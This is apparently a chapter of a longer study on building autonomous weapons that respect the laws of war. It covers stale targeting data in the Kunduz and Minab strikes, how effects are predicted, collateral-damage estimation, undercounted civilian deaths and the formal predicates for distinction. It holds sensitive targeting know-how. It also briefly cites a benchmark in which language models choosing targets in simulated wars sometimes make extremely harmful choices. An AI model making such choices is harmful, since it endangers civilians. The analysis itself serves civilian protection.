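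The number of civilians in a building changes faster than the building's legal status. If 300 children attend a school for six hours a day, five days a week, the weekly average is about 54. That figure is far too low for ten on a Monday morning and too high for midnight, unless families have taken shelter in the classrooms. The proportionality test for an attack on a neighbouring target should therefore use the figure for the hour of the attack. An empty school is still a civilian object, so a low figure at night does not permit an attack on the school itself.

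### Choices in building the model

A fixed map can include facts that a sensor on a weapon would miss, such as a plain concrete building's use as a clinic. Analysts and lawyers have time to examine the map, and the weapon can still use it when the radio link fails. However, the map starts to go out of date as soon as they finish it.

Live sensing can detect people and vehicles that no map includes. But cameras can't see through roofs, an enemy can put out decoys, and bad weather makes objects harder to identify. The Pentagon's Maven software identified fewer than 30% of objects correctly in poor conditions, according to 2024 figures cited by Air Force Times.

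Most designers would want to use both the map and the sensors, and would then have to decide what happens when they conflict. A cautious rule allows an attack only when both support it. An outdated "hospital" label on the map would then protect soldiers who have taken over the building until someone corrects the label. That is a real military disadvantage, but an outdated "barracks" label could no longer authorise an attack by itself.

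In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) asks for detailed digital models of the civilian environment, updated in real time, so that decision-makers understand where they are using force. She ranks this among the difficult and expensive improvements, well behind better legal reviews.

Designers also have to choose between a closed list of categories and one that includes an explicit "unknown". A closed list is simpler to test because every object is assigned to a defined category, but an object that belongs to none of them will be misclassified. Suppose the list contains only rocket launchers and buses, both equally common, and the machine detects a lorry carrying a well-drilling rig. If only 1 launcher in 1,000 and 1 bus in 10,000 produce readings like these, the machine calculates a 91% probability that the lorry is a launcher, even though such readings are rare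 for both categories.

If "unknown" is added with a prior probability of 5%, and 2% of unknown objects produce such readings, the probability of a launcher falls to 31% and that of "unknown" rises to 66%. The machine can then treat the rig as something it may not attack. But the 2% is a guess, because nobody can collect a representative sample of things that nobody thought of. The machine will classify the rig as a launcher again if the guess is too low, and will attack almost nothing if it is too high, in which case an enemy can protect real launchers by making them look odd.

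At a fixed budget, a finer grid gives more detail but older data. A city ten kilometres square contains 400 squares with sides of 500 metres, or a million with sides of 10 metres. The large squares group a school with the military base next door. But if analysts can label 10,000 squares a day, they finish the coarse map on the first morning and the fine one after 100 days, when the earliest labels are over three months old. A reasonable compromise is to outline each building and check the sensitive ones most often, provided that someone knows which ones are sensitive.

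Finally, a force can build one model for all places or one for each theatre (a region where it might fight). A single model needs only one set of proofs and tests, and it is ready when a war begins somewhere unexpected. A local model can include details such as which days children go to school, what an ambulance looks like and how soldiers there usually surrender. But building one takes time, so a force that relies on local models will sometimes go to war before the right one exists. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by the Los Angeles Times, describes American targeting records for Syria, some of which were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand targets.

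### Why variety is the hard part

Most of a desert map is empty, and the difficult facts are about a few things that move, such as whether a pickup belongs to fighters or herders and where families camp in each season.

A model built for a desert lacks fields for facts that matter in a port, such as who owns a ship, what is in its hold, and whether a crane unloading grain today unloaded ammunition yesterday. In a city, even exact map coordinates might not distinguish a command post on the third floor from a bakery below it or families sheltering in the basement. Objects also depend on one another. A substation might supply both an air-defence radar and a hospital's ventilators, so the state must include these connections as well as the three objects.

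More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. A million extra photographs of desert vehicles would improve vehicle recognition, but they would not add a field for the floor of a building. Somebody has to realise that the field is missing and find a source for it.

Even with the right fields, nobody could test every state of a city. A block of 40 buildings with five possible uses each has 5⁴⁰ combinations, or about 9 × 10²⁷, without counting the people. Designers can make the problem manageable by modelling each building separately, but the model then leaves out connections like the one between the substation and the hospital.

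Existing autonomous weapons mostly avoid these difficulties. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use them against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or barriers keep civilians out. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles can work with just the tracks of approaching objects and the positions of friendly and neutral craft. Conroy cites such guns as evidence that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of behaviour. The guns support that claim, but they are also evidence of how much a simple environment helps. Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates can keep its environment simple. The ICRC warns that the risk of striking the wrong person or object may grow as the surroundings become more complex, and that deception and hacking make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

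### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people (Garamone, *Centcom Commander*, 2016). CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, published the military's inquiry in April 2016 as *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*.

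US commanders had received the hospital's coordinates well before the attack, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). The hospital was also on the American no-strike list. But General Joseph Votel, then head of CENTCOM, explained in Talking Points Memo's *US General* that the gunship took off at short notice and its crew had not loaded the list into the onboard systems.

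The Washington Times (2016) reported that the aircraft came under fire on the way and lost contact with the special operations team that had asked for support. Its crew then tried to identify a Taliban-held building by sight, but chose the hospital, which was about 400 metres from the building and broadly resembled it. The Intercept (2016) reported that investigators found nobody was shooting from the hospital at the time.

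According to a CENTCOM summary, the crew began firing at about 2:08 a.m. US officials began receiving messages at about 2:19 that the hospital was under attack, but with fighting all around the city, it was not clear at first who was attacking it. The messages passed through several levels of command before the American commander on the ground realised that the gunship was firing at the hospital. He stopped the attack at about 2:38, about 19 minutes after the first warning.

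This account comes from the force that carried out the attack. Votel attributed the attack to human error and to communications and equipment failures. MSF called it a war crime and demanded an independent investigation.

The rule itself was sound, and a programmer would write it like this:

- Permitted(s, attack x) → ¬OnList(x)

If the list is missing and the program treats a missing list as an empty one, OnList(x) is false for every building in the city, so the rule forbids nothing. A second condition, ListLoaded(s), would have stopped the attack at this point. Votel said the military now requires crews to load such data before a flight, which addresses the same fault.

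But loading the list might not have been enough, because the crew believed they were attacking the Taliban building. If the program had looked up that building's coordinates, it would have found no entry and allowed the attack. The lookup has to use the point at which the guns are actually aimed. The map also has to be fine enough to separate the two buildings, which could have shared one of the 500-metre squares in the earlier example.

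The 19 minutes show a different gap, because people outside the aircraft knew what was happening but that information took too long to reach anyone who could act on it. A weapon with an excellent map and good cameras would have the same weakness if nobody could change its state during an attack.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October, so most of what is public about the cause comes from unnamed officials speaking to news organisations. These officials agree that the targeting data was out of date.

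The school building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and pink and blue walls appeared. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's code for the building still marked it as a military target when the record reached CENTCOM. Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* cites two sources who also said officials appeared to have used old intelligence.

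The Los Angeles Times article describes an analyst who noticed the change and commented on it in 2019, in a digital tool with no connection to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several times in later years without correcting the database. The same database holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists. Checking one against the other is a weak safeguard because both may depend on the same outdated information.

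The software did track the age of its records. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the targeting platform displayed alerts about records that needed to be verified again, and that commanders in a hurry set them aside. Staff had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. A mobile launcher reasonably gets checked more often than a building, but the building had gone years without a check. An expiry rule offers little protection if it only produces a warning that a busy person can dismiss.

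Reports differ about the role of artificial intelligence in the strike, but their accounts are compatible. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed human analysts who had missed changes in the images and public information about the school. A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, found that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies. People let the record go stale, and some of them assumed that Maven would detect this. A specification should therefore name the component that checks the age of each fact and state what happens if the check fails.

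Minab also shows the danger of a coarse map. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) placed the school inside the same walled compound as the base. A Washington Post analysis, also in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that new walls had separated a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings in 2022. Labeling the whole compound as military would have misclassified the school and the clinic, even if the rest of the base was still military.

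Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to Zee News, a UN-backed fact-finding mission went further and concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Neither criticism requires a new rule about schools, because the existing rule already prohibited an attack on this one, which the database had misclassified.

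### Signs of a failing model

Operators can notice some of these faults before an attack. Stale entries are the easiest to find, but an average age can hide dangerously old ones. If 95 records are a month old and 5 are ten years old, the average age is about seven months. A better measure is the number of records past their expiry period, with a separate count for places where civilians might be.

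The date must be when the observation was made, not when the record was last edited. The Minab building was reviewed several times, so a "last reviewed" field would have made its record look recent even though the underlying picture was old.

Conflict between sources is another useful sign. The Los Angeles Times article mentions the idea of automatically comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Palantir has since added a check for inconsistent intelligence to Maven, and Zee News reports that it has already found anomalies. Agreement is less informative, since two databases may contain the same copied mistake.

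Objects that fit no category suggest that the model does not fit the environment. If 2% of objects were "unknown" in trials and 15% are unknown in the field, the machine has probably entered surroundings that its designers did not anticipate. A model with a closed list of categories cannot label objects "unknown", but its sensor readings can still reveal a poor fit. If an object's readings are very improbable under every category, the best match is only weak evidence of what the object is.

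Comparing the model's predictions about ordinary things with sensor data also tests the model. If it predicts an empty street at three in the afternoon and the camera shows sixty people, its figures for the next street deserve less trust too. If a bridge appears 300 metres from its position on the map, the machine may be wrong about its own location, in which case it will also misplace every entry on the no-strike list.

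Missing data is harder to notice because the screen looks normal. Before each mission, a program can check that the no-strike list has loaded, that its date is recent and that it includes a few well-known sites that belong on it. In Kunduz, the trauma hospital would have been an obvious site to check for.

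## Describing candidate actions and predicting their effects

Once the machine has a description of its surroundings, it needs a list of actions it could take and a prediction of each action's effects. The legal tests can compare only the actions on that list.

### What belongs on the list

A designer might record a complete plan of attack as:

a = (target, means, aim point, time, warning, abort conditions)

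"Attack the rocket launcher" is too vague to be an action, since the danger to civilians depends on the other five parts. Firing a different munition at the same launcher, or the same munition twenty minutes later, is a separate action and needs its own prediction. Abort conditions also change the prediction, because a missile that can turn away from a passing bus after launch is less dangerous than one that cannot.

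Article 57 requires attackers to consider more than different ways of firing now, so the list also needs:

- waiting, looking again and then deciding
- warning civilians before the attack
- attacking another target that offers a similar advantage
- not attacking

A machine can choose only precautions that it can represent. If its list of candidate actions contains only three munitions to fire immediately, the test for minimising harm will select the least harmful of the three. The log will show that the machine passed the test, even if waiting ten minutes would have endangered nobody. No later check will catch the omission, because all of them start from the same list.

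Human planners already use such options. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) reports what officers said at the air base in Qatar that directed American-led strikes on the Islamic State (ISIS). If a target stood near an office building, planners might attack at night. In a crowded area, they might choose a weapon with a smaller blast. In Deir al-Zour, Syria, an aircraft fired warning shots near a shed, and two people ran out before the strike. To consider these precautions, a program needs fields for the time, the means and the warning.

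Some options involve no explosion. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a team with one hour to plan how to suppress an air-defence network without firing on it, and treats the loss of civilian fibre-optic connections as the harm to weigh. A program that records only deaths and damaged buildings would score that option as harmless, so adding a new kind of action can also require recording a new kind of harm.

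The program must always have the option of not attacking, or it will have to choose an unlawful attack when every attack is unlawful. By convention, this option scores zero for both harm and success, although it can have consequences. For example, a launcher that is not attacked may go on to fire at a town. A designer should count the benefit of preventing that fire once, as part of what an attack would achieve. Also adding the townspeople's deaths to the harm of not attacking would count them twice.

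### Probabilities of outcomes

An effects model gives the probability of each outcome r if the machine takes action a in state s, written P(r | s, a). Since the machine has only a belief state, it weights these predictions by the probability b(s) of each possible state:

P(r | a) = Σ b(s) × P(r | s, a)

Suppose a rocket launcher stands in a field near a farmhouse and a road, and the machine could attack the launcher now. All the numbers in this example are invented.

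| Possible state | Probability of the state | Outcome if the blast reaches the people | Probability that it does | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minibus is passing | 0.125 | 6 deaths | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| The road is empty, but two people are in the farmyard | 0.25 | 2 deaths | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Nobody is near | 0.625 | – | – | – |

The remaining probability, 0.70, is the chance that no civilian dies. The expected number of deaths is 0.10 × 6 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.0.

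Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate helps the machine find precautions. If a drone checks the road and detects no minibus coming, the expected number of deaths falls from 1.0 to about 0.46. A more accurate weapon would instead reduce the 0.8. A model that stores only the final figure of 1.0 cannot show which precaution would help more.

The model should also predict success and harm jointly. If the attack has a 0.9 chance of destroying the launcher and a 0.3 chance of killing civilians, whether a miss would kill civilians in the farmyard or land in an empty field cannot be determined from these two probabilities alone. The difference matters if the machine would fire again after a miss, because the first shot might already have killed someone.

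### The launcher and four options

The same method gives a prediction for each option:

| Action | Chance of success | Civilian deaths and their probabilities | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 0.9 | 0 (0.70), 2 (0.20), 6 (0.10) | 1.0 |
| Wait an hour | 0.6 | 0 (0.95), 2 (0.05) | 0.1 |
| Attack now with smaller effect | 0.7 | 0 (0.85), 2 (0.15) | 0.3 |
| No attack | 0 | 0 (1.00) | 0 |

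Here, waiting an hour means attacking after an hour if the launcher is still there and the attack still passes the tests. The chance that the crew will stay that long is about two in three, so the chance of destroying the launcher is about 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. After an hour, the minibus will have finished its round and people will probably have left the yard. The smaller munition is less likely to destroy the launcher, but its blast does not reach the road.

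Each option with a higher chance of success also has more expected deaths, so the table alone isn't enough to choose between them. The proportionality test determines whether the harm from any of these attacks would be excessive.

The averages also omit how likely each level of harm is. Attacking now has an expected harm of one death, but it never kills exactly one person. Seven times in ten it kills nobody, and one time in ten it kills six people. A strike certain to kill one person would have the same average. A program that keeps only the average cannot distinguish the two strikes, though a commander might well treat them differently.

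The worst case cannot replace the average, because it leaves out probability. Waiting and using the smaller munition both have a worst case of two deaths, but that outcome is three times as likely with the smaller munition. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of how language models choose targets in simulated wars, reports both an average and a maximum for simulated civilian casualties, because a model with a moderate average may still make extremely harmful choices in some simulations. Its maximum is the average of the worst choice in each simulation, so many mild runs could still hide one catastrophic run. It is safer to store the whole list of outcomes and calculate whatever summary a test needs.

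A threshold for unlikely outcomes, like the one in the targeting framework described earlier, would also leave out the six deaths if a designer set it at 15%, and the program would report 0.4 expected deaths. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract discussions of the law tend to use a threshold too, counting harm only if it is certain enough.

### Too many options

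The number of fully specified options grows quickly. With three targets, four munitions, five aim points for each target, twelve starting times and a choice of whether to warn, there are 3 × 4 × 5 × 12 × 2 = 1,440 possible attacks. There are about 2.1 million possible sequences of two attacks and about 3 billion sequences of three. Each option needs a prediction of its effects for every possible state.

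Leaving out sequences would exclude some of the best options, though it would keep the number of candidates small. Suppose the launcher has broken down and cannot move. The machine could fire the smaller munition, check the result, and fire again only if the first shot failed. If the two shots are independent, the chance of success is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and the expected number of deaths is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39. This sequence is slightly more likely to succeed than the single large attack, with less than half the expected deaths.

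Programs therefore have to shorten the list, and a careless method will remove the precautions first. If a program keeps only the hundred options with the highest chance of success, it will fill the list with slight variations of "attack now" and drop waiting, which has a 0.6 chance of success. The program would then apply the legal tests only to versions of the most dangerous choice.

A safer method removes the absolutely forbidden actions first. It then deletes an attack only if another attack on the same target is at least as likely to succeed and no more likely to exceed any given number of deaths. It always keeps the option of not attacking, and keeps at least one version each of waiting and warning where possible. The method still requires a lot of searching, as does Arkin's prototype, which the account of controllers will describe.

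### The official American method

Armed forces already predict civilian harm before many attacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the method for American commands. Defense Daily, a trade publication, describes a later edition as classified, so some details may have changed.

The method starts from five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are civilians, protected objects or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure? Would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander need to decide?

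To answer the third question, analysts look for a less harmful way to attack the chosen target before they estimate casualties. The question does not cover other targets, so a program built around these questions would need another component to apply Article 57(3).

The analysis has up to five levels. At the first four, analysts mostly look for civilian objects inside an area around the target where the weapon could do unacceptable harm. If there are none, they rate the risk "low" and stop. Otherwise they move to the next level, which uses more specific information about the weapon and its surroundings and places more restrictions on the attack. The fifth level estimates casualties. A "low" rating means the risk is below a set limit, so an attack rated "low" may still kill people.

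The figures come from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. The Joint Chiefs warn against treating the results as "ground truth" or an exact science, and warn that estimates go out of date. The launcher would therefore have to make a new prediction after waiting the hour.

The method leaves out several sources of harm:

- weapons that malfunction
- passing cars and pedestrians whose presence analysts cannot reasonably predict
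- secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition or fuel

These omissions matter in the launcher example. If analysts could not predict the minibus, the estimate would leave it out, and expected deaths would fall from 1.0 to 0.4. The rockets on the launcher might also explode, adding harm that neither figure includes. The weapon data also assume rolling ground and soft soil, and the dangerous area can be significantly larger on flat, open ground.

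The estimate leaves out harm from secondary explosions, so the Joint Chiefs tell commanders to keep that additional risk in mind. This is reasonable when a commander reads the estimate. If an autonomous weapon used the same estimate, no commander would read it at the moment of attack, so the weapon's designers would have to model the omitted harms or forbid attacks where those harms are likely.

Artificial intelligence may not fill these gaps. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) describes military software that simulates battles, helps estimate collateral damage and suggests better ways to strike. Dorsey warns that such software may reduce a legal judgement to a computation. If it uses the official figures as input, it will also leave out the minibus.

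### How often strikes kill civilians

A spokesman for the coalition fighting ISIS told Khan and Gopal that it was running "one of the most precise air campaigns in military history". By the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157.

Khan and Gopal tested this claim in three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had recently lost: the centre of Shura, a small town; the centre of Qaiyara, a larger one; and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in Mosul. They visited the sites of all 103 airstrikes from the period of ISIS control. They interviewed witnesses, looked for bomb fragments and signs of fighters in the rubble, compared satellite images, mapped ISIS houses and facilities door to door, and checked each allegation with local officials.

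To separate coalition strikes from those of the Iraqi Air Force, coalition analysts compared the sites with their own log. They classified 30 sites as probable coalition strikes because the log recorded a strike within 50 metres of each.

| Sites counted | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | at least 21 |
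| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | at least 54 |

Both counts give a rate of about one in five, 31 times the official figure. The wider limit might include some Iraqi strikes, but there were reasons to consider it. For example, the nearest coalition strike in the log was 600 metres from Qaiyara's water-sanitation facility, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the facility.

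The sample is small and comes from only three places. If the 30 strikes were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 39%. Even 8% would be about twelve times the official rate. But the sites were all in built-up areas, and the coalition's 14,000 strikes presumably included many in emptier places, so one in five may be too high for the whole campaign. On the other hand, the sample excludes all strikes after a December 2016 rule change that let more commanders call them in, and it excludes western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths.

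The coalition's former commander had dismissed outside groups' high estimates on the grounds that they relied on scant information from a distance. That objection does not apply to a survey of bomb sites. The coalition had still not responded publicly three weeks after publication, according to Airwars (2017), a group that monitors civilian casualties.

The survey compares deaths found on the ground with deaths the coalition acknowledged, not with what planners predicted before each strike, so it cannot directly measure the error of the estimation method. It does suggest where much of the error came from. In about a third of the deadly strikes, the victims appeared to have been near an ISIS target, and a better effects model might have helped. In about half, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target nearby.

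In one case outside the sample, aircraft destroyed two family homes in Mosul in September 2015 and killed four people. The coalition published a video of the strike and described the houses as a car-bomb factory. The bombs hit exactly where the crew aimed them. An effects model could have predicted the blast perfectly and still left the family out of its prediction, because the environment state described the wrong kind of building. The Joint Chiefs likewise attribute most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets in a footnote.

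A later case had a similar cause. NTD's *Pentagon Publishes New Guidance to Limit Civilian War Casualties* recounts a New York Times report that an American strike near Baghouz, Syria, in March 2019 killed as many as 70 civilians. A Pentagon review found no violation of the laws of war, but it did find that the commander on the ground had repeatedly received faulty confirmation that no civilians were in the area. A model given an input of zero civilians will predict zero civilian deaths for any weapon.

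### Checking the predictions

To check an effects model, its designers need to compare its predictions with what happened. If the model gives each of 200 strikes a 5% chance of killing a civilian, and it is accurate, about 10 of the strikes will kill civilians. If investigators find that 40 did, the model understates the danger.

Checking a model's predictions against official counts works only if investigators find the dead. Suppose 40 of 200 strikes were deadly, but the official count finds deadly strikes at the coalition's rate of one in 157, and so records only one or two. A designer who adjusts the model to fit that count will conclude that 5% was too high, although the true rate was 20%, and the next version will be even more wrong. An automatic learning system could repeat this mistake after every update.

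According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon has said that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates its method with analyses of weapons and strikes. Another Defense Daily article quotes the view that recalibration could correct any systematic underestimate. Both claims depend on the quality of the counts after strikes. The coalition did not routinely send investigators to bomb sites in Iraq, citing access and security. CERL (2025), an American research centre on ethics and law, cited press reports that the Pentagon was moving to close its programme for reducing civilian harm and the related centre for protecting civilians. Closing them could make the missing data harder to collect.

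Investigators should also visit the sites of a random selection of strikes, including those that nobody complained about. Otherwise the model will be trained mainly on strikes where relatives survived and had a working telephone to report them.

### Harm that comes later

Some of the harm from an attack begins after the explosion. According to Khan and Gopal, at least 18 civilians died when aircraft bombed an electrical substation in the Aden neighbourhood in April 2015. Losing a substation can also shut down hospitals, refrigerators and water pumps in places the blast did not reach.

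Suppose a strike on a substation is expected to cause 0.1 deaths directly and cuts power to a hospital and a waterworks. Generators cover the first day, and each further day of the outage causes 0.5 expected deaths. Repairs take 1 day with probability 0.5, 3 days with probability 0.3 and 14 days with probability 0.2. The expected time without any power is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 13 = 3.2 days, which adds 1.6 expected deaths.

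The prediction therefore depends on when the model stops counting:

| Period covered | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| First day | 0.1 |
| First three days | 0.6 |
| Until repairs are complete | 1.7 |

If a designer ends the predictions after the first day because they are most reliable then, the model will omit most of the harm. The ICRC's view that reasonably foreseeable indirect harm counts is a better basis for choosing where to stop. Most of the delayed deaths in the example result from slow repair, and repairs are likely to be slower in wartime, when crews may be unable to reach the site or get parts.

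The official American method covers some effects beyond the blast, including chemical plumes and flooding. But an area drawn around a substation will not include a patient across the city who depends on its electricity. To predict that harm, the model must include the connections between buildings described in the previous section.

It also needs a prediction for not attacking, because the harm from the attack is the difference between the two predictions. If the power station would run out of fuel in two days anyway, the strike does not cause all the deaths from a two-week blackout. A planner could misuse this comparison by assuming that the power would soon have failed, which can make almost any strike look harmless.

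### One strike or a whole campaign

Small risks also add up over repeated attacks, which an estimate for a single attack doesn't show. If a force makes ten attacks like "attack now", each with an independent 10% chance of killing six people, the chance that at least one of them kills six people is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on moral responsibility in human-machine teams, describes collateral damage as "systemic" when it results from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. Changing those rules can prevent far more deaths than improving one strike. If a program fires the larger munition by default, and the smaller one would suffice in 50 of its attacks on launchers, changing the default would save 50 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 35 lives on average. A programmer makes this choice once, probably long before any of the attacks.

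The proportionality rule applies to an attack, so assessing the campaign as a whole cannot replace assessing each attack. The machine should do both, and each assessment must use the same scope for harm and advantage. Suppose ten strikes together bring an advantage of 10, and each causes 2 units of harm. If the machine compares each strike's harm with the whole campaign's advantage, it compares 2 with 10 every time, although the total harm is 20.

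How a program combines several aim points matters for the same reason. When a facility has more than one aim point, the Joint Chiefs generally give the whole facility the highest risk rating of any of them. That makes sense for a category such as "low", but deaths have to be added. If strikes on three aim points would each kill a different person, the total is three deaths, whereas taking the highest figure would give one.

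The combined harm from several attacks can also exceed the sum of the harms predicted for each attack separately. Suppose two substations supply a hospital and either one is enough, so the hospital loses power only if both are destroyed. If two weapons plan at the same time to destroy one substation each, and each plans from a state in which the other substation still works, both will predict that the hospital keeps its power. For either to predict the blackout, they would have to share their plans as well as information about damage already done.

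## Checking the principle of discrimination

No amount of military advantage justifies aiming at a civilian, so the machine has to establish the status of each target before it weighs harm against advantage. The targeting framework described earlier assumes that this check exists. To build it, designers have to break the legal categories into predicates and decide what level of certainty is required before the machine acts on them.

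### Objects

Article 52's two conditions for a military objective translate directly into predicates:

- MilitaryObjective(x, s) ↔ Contributes(x, s) ∧ Advantage(x, s)

The double arrow means "if and only if". Contributes(x, s) stands for an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and Advantage(x, s) for a definite military advantage from attacking x in the present state. A program has to check both conditions, though programmers may be tempted to check only the first, because it looks more like a problem of recognising objects. If enemy troops bring supplies over a footbridge, and a ford beside it would serve them just as well, the bridge contributes to their military action, but destroying it might give the attacker no advantage.

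The four ways of contributing (nature, location, purpose and use) differ in how much a sensor can detect. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, and their status rarely changes. A civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. Purpose is even harder to detect because it depends on what the enemy intends to do. According to the ICRC, a weapon that reacts to the signature of a type of military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

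Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, is much more favourable to these weapons but agrees that such objects are the easy case, calling their identification a "rather straightforward exercise in object recognition". Yet some anti-tank weapons search for particular sounds or vibrations and may mistake construction or farm machinery for armour, and missiles that home in on radar may strike a civilian radar station. Wood also notes that Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have both used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount assaults. When an army does this, some of the targets it presents are military by use rather than by nature, and a machine has more trouble identifying them.

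### People

For people, the basic constraint is:

- Permitted(s, attack x) → Fighter(x, s) ∨ Participating(x, s)

The symbol ∨ means "or". Fighters here are members of an organised armed group who have a continuing combat role, and members of the armed forces other than medical personnel and chaplains. An attacker may target them even when they are not fighting. Participating(x, s) covers civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. The next section covers surrender and wounds, which can remove a person from either category.

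In a war between uniformed armies, Fighter(x, s) depends mostly on clothing, and Wood argues that machines can already recognize uniforms. But in many civil wars, fighters wear ordinary clothes and civilians carry rifles for protection, so the machine has to judge what people are doing.

The main attempt to define direct participation is the *Interpretive Guidance* that the ICRC published in 2009 after consulting about forty experts. Schmitt (2012) lists its three elements as threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus. A civilian's act has to meet all three:

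- Participating(x, s) ↔ Harm(act) ∧ Direct(act) ∧ Nexus(act)

According to Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities*, the first element of direct participation requires that the act be likely to damage the opposing side's military operations or capacity, or to harm protected people or property. The second requires that the act cause the harm in one step, for example as an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. The third requires a connection between the act and the conflict. The ICRC's position paper gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He loses his protection during the theft if he is stealing to help the enemy, which is direct participation, but keeps it if he is stealing for personal gain, even though a camera could record the same theft in both cases.

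The guidance has critics, including Schmitt, an American law professor who published an analysis of it. Its requirement of a single causal step can be read strictly or loosely. A man who assembles a roadside bomb in a workshop harms nobody until someone else plants it. He remains a protected civilian while he works if the requirement is read strictly, but a looser reading makes him a target. Wood says that carrying supplies to combat units can amount to direct participation, though a strict reading would often exclude it. A lawyer must choose between these readings before a designer can program Direct(act).

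The predicates therefore need different kinds of evidence:

| Predicate | Depends mainly on | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Object military by nature | Appearance | A digger that sounds like a tank |
| Object military by location | Terrain and military plans | A hill that matters only if troops advance past it |
| Object military by use | Conduct of the people using it | A lorry carrying soldiers or refugees |
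| Object military by purpose | Enemy intentions | A bridge that troops may cross tomorrow |
| Definite advantage | The wider military situation | The footbridge beside the ford |
| Fighter | Appearance or intelligence | A medic in uniform |
| Harm | Conduct | A man with digging tools beside a road |
| Direct | Context and likely consequences | The bomb-maker |
| Nexus | Intent and context | The weapons thief |

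If a legal test is broken into predicates, the confidence threshold has to apply to the conclusion rather than to each predicate separately. Suppose the machine is 90% sure that a person meets each of the three elements of direct participation, and the three uncertainties are independent. The probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A program that compares each element separately with a 90% threshold would accept this person as a target, although there is more than a one in four chance that he is a protected civilian.

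Wood suggests a narrower test that relies on visible conduct. When a machine cannot tell fighters from civilians, it should treat everyone as a civilian until it has conclusive evidence of direct participation. It would check whether a person is armed and whether he is using the weapon in a way that makes him a lawful target, for example by pointing it at friendly troops. The test's main attraction is that it is stricter than the law, but it would miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone.

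The test handles one well-known objection fairly well. Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, imagines soldiers arriving at a house where boys are wearing the kirpan, a ceremonial Sikh dagger. The boys run towards the soldiers after a ball, and their father shouts and runs after them. A machine could interpret this as three armed people attacking. A program that looks only for armed people approaching quickly would make this mistake, but one that also checks how they are using their weapons would hold its fire, provided it can see that nobody has drawn a dagger. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2012, but visible conduct still doesn't always show whether someone is attacking. For example, a shopkeeper who points a rifle at looters may be aiming towards soldiers he has not noticed.

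### How much doubt the law allows

If any doubt at all triggered Additional Protocol I's presumption of civilian status, a machine could attack almost nothing, because it can hardly ever be certain. The usual engineering solution is a confidence threshold, τ:

- Permitted(s, attack x) → P(x is a lawful target | evidence) ≥ τ

The law does not give a value for τ, and lawyers disagree about whether it can have one.

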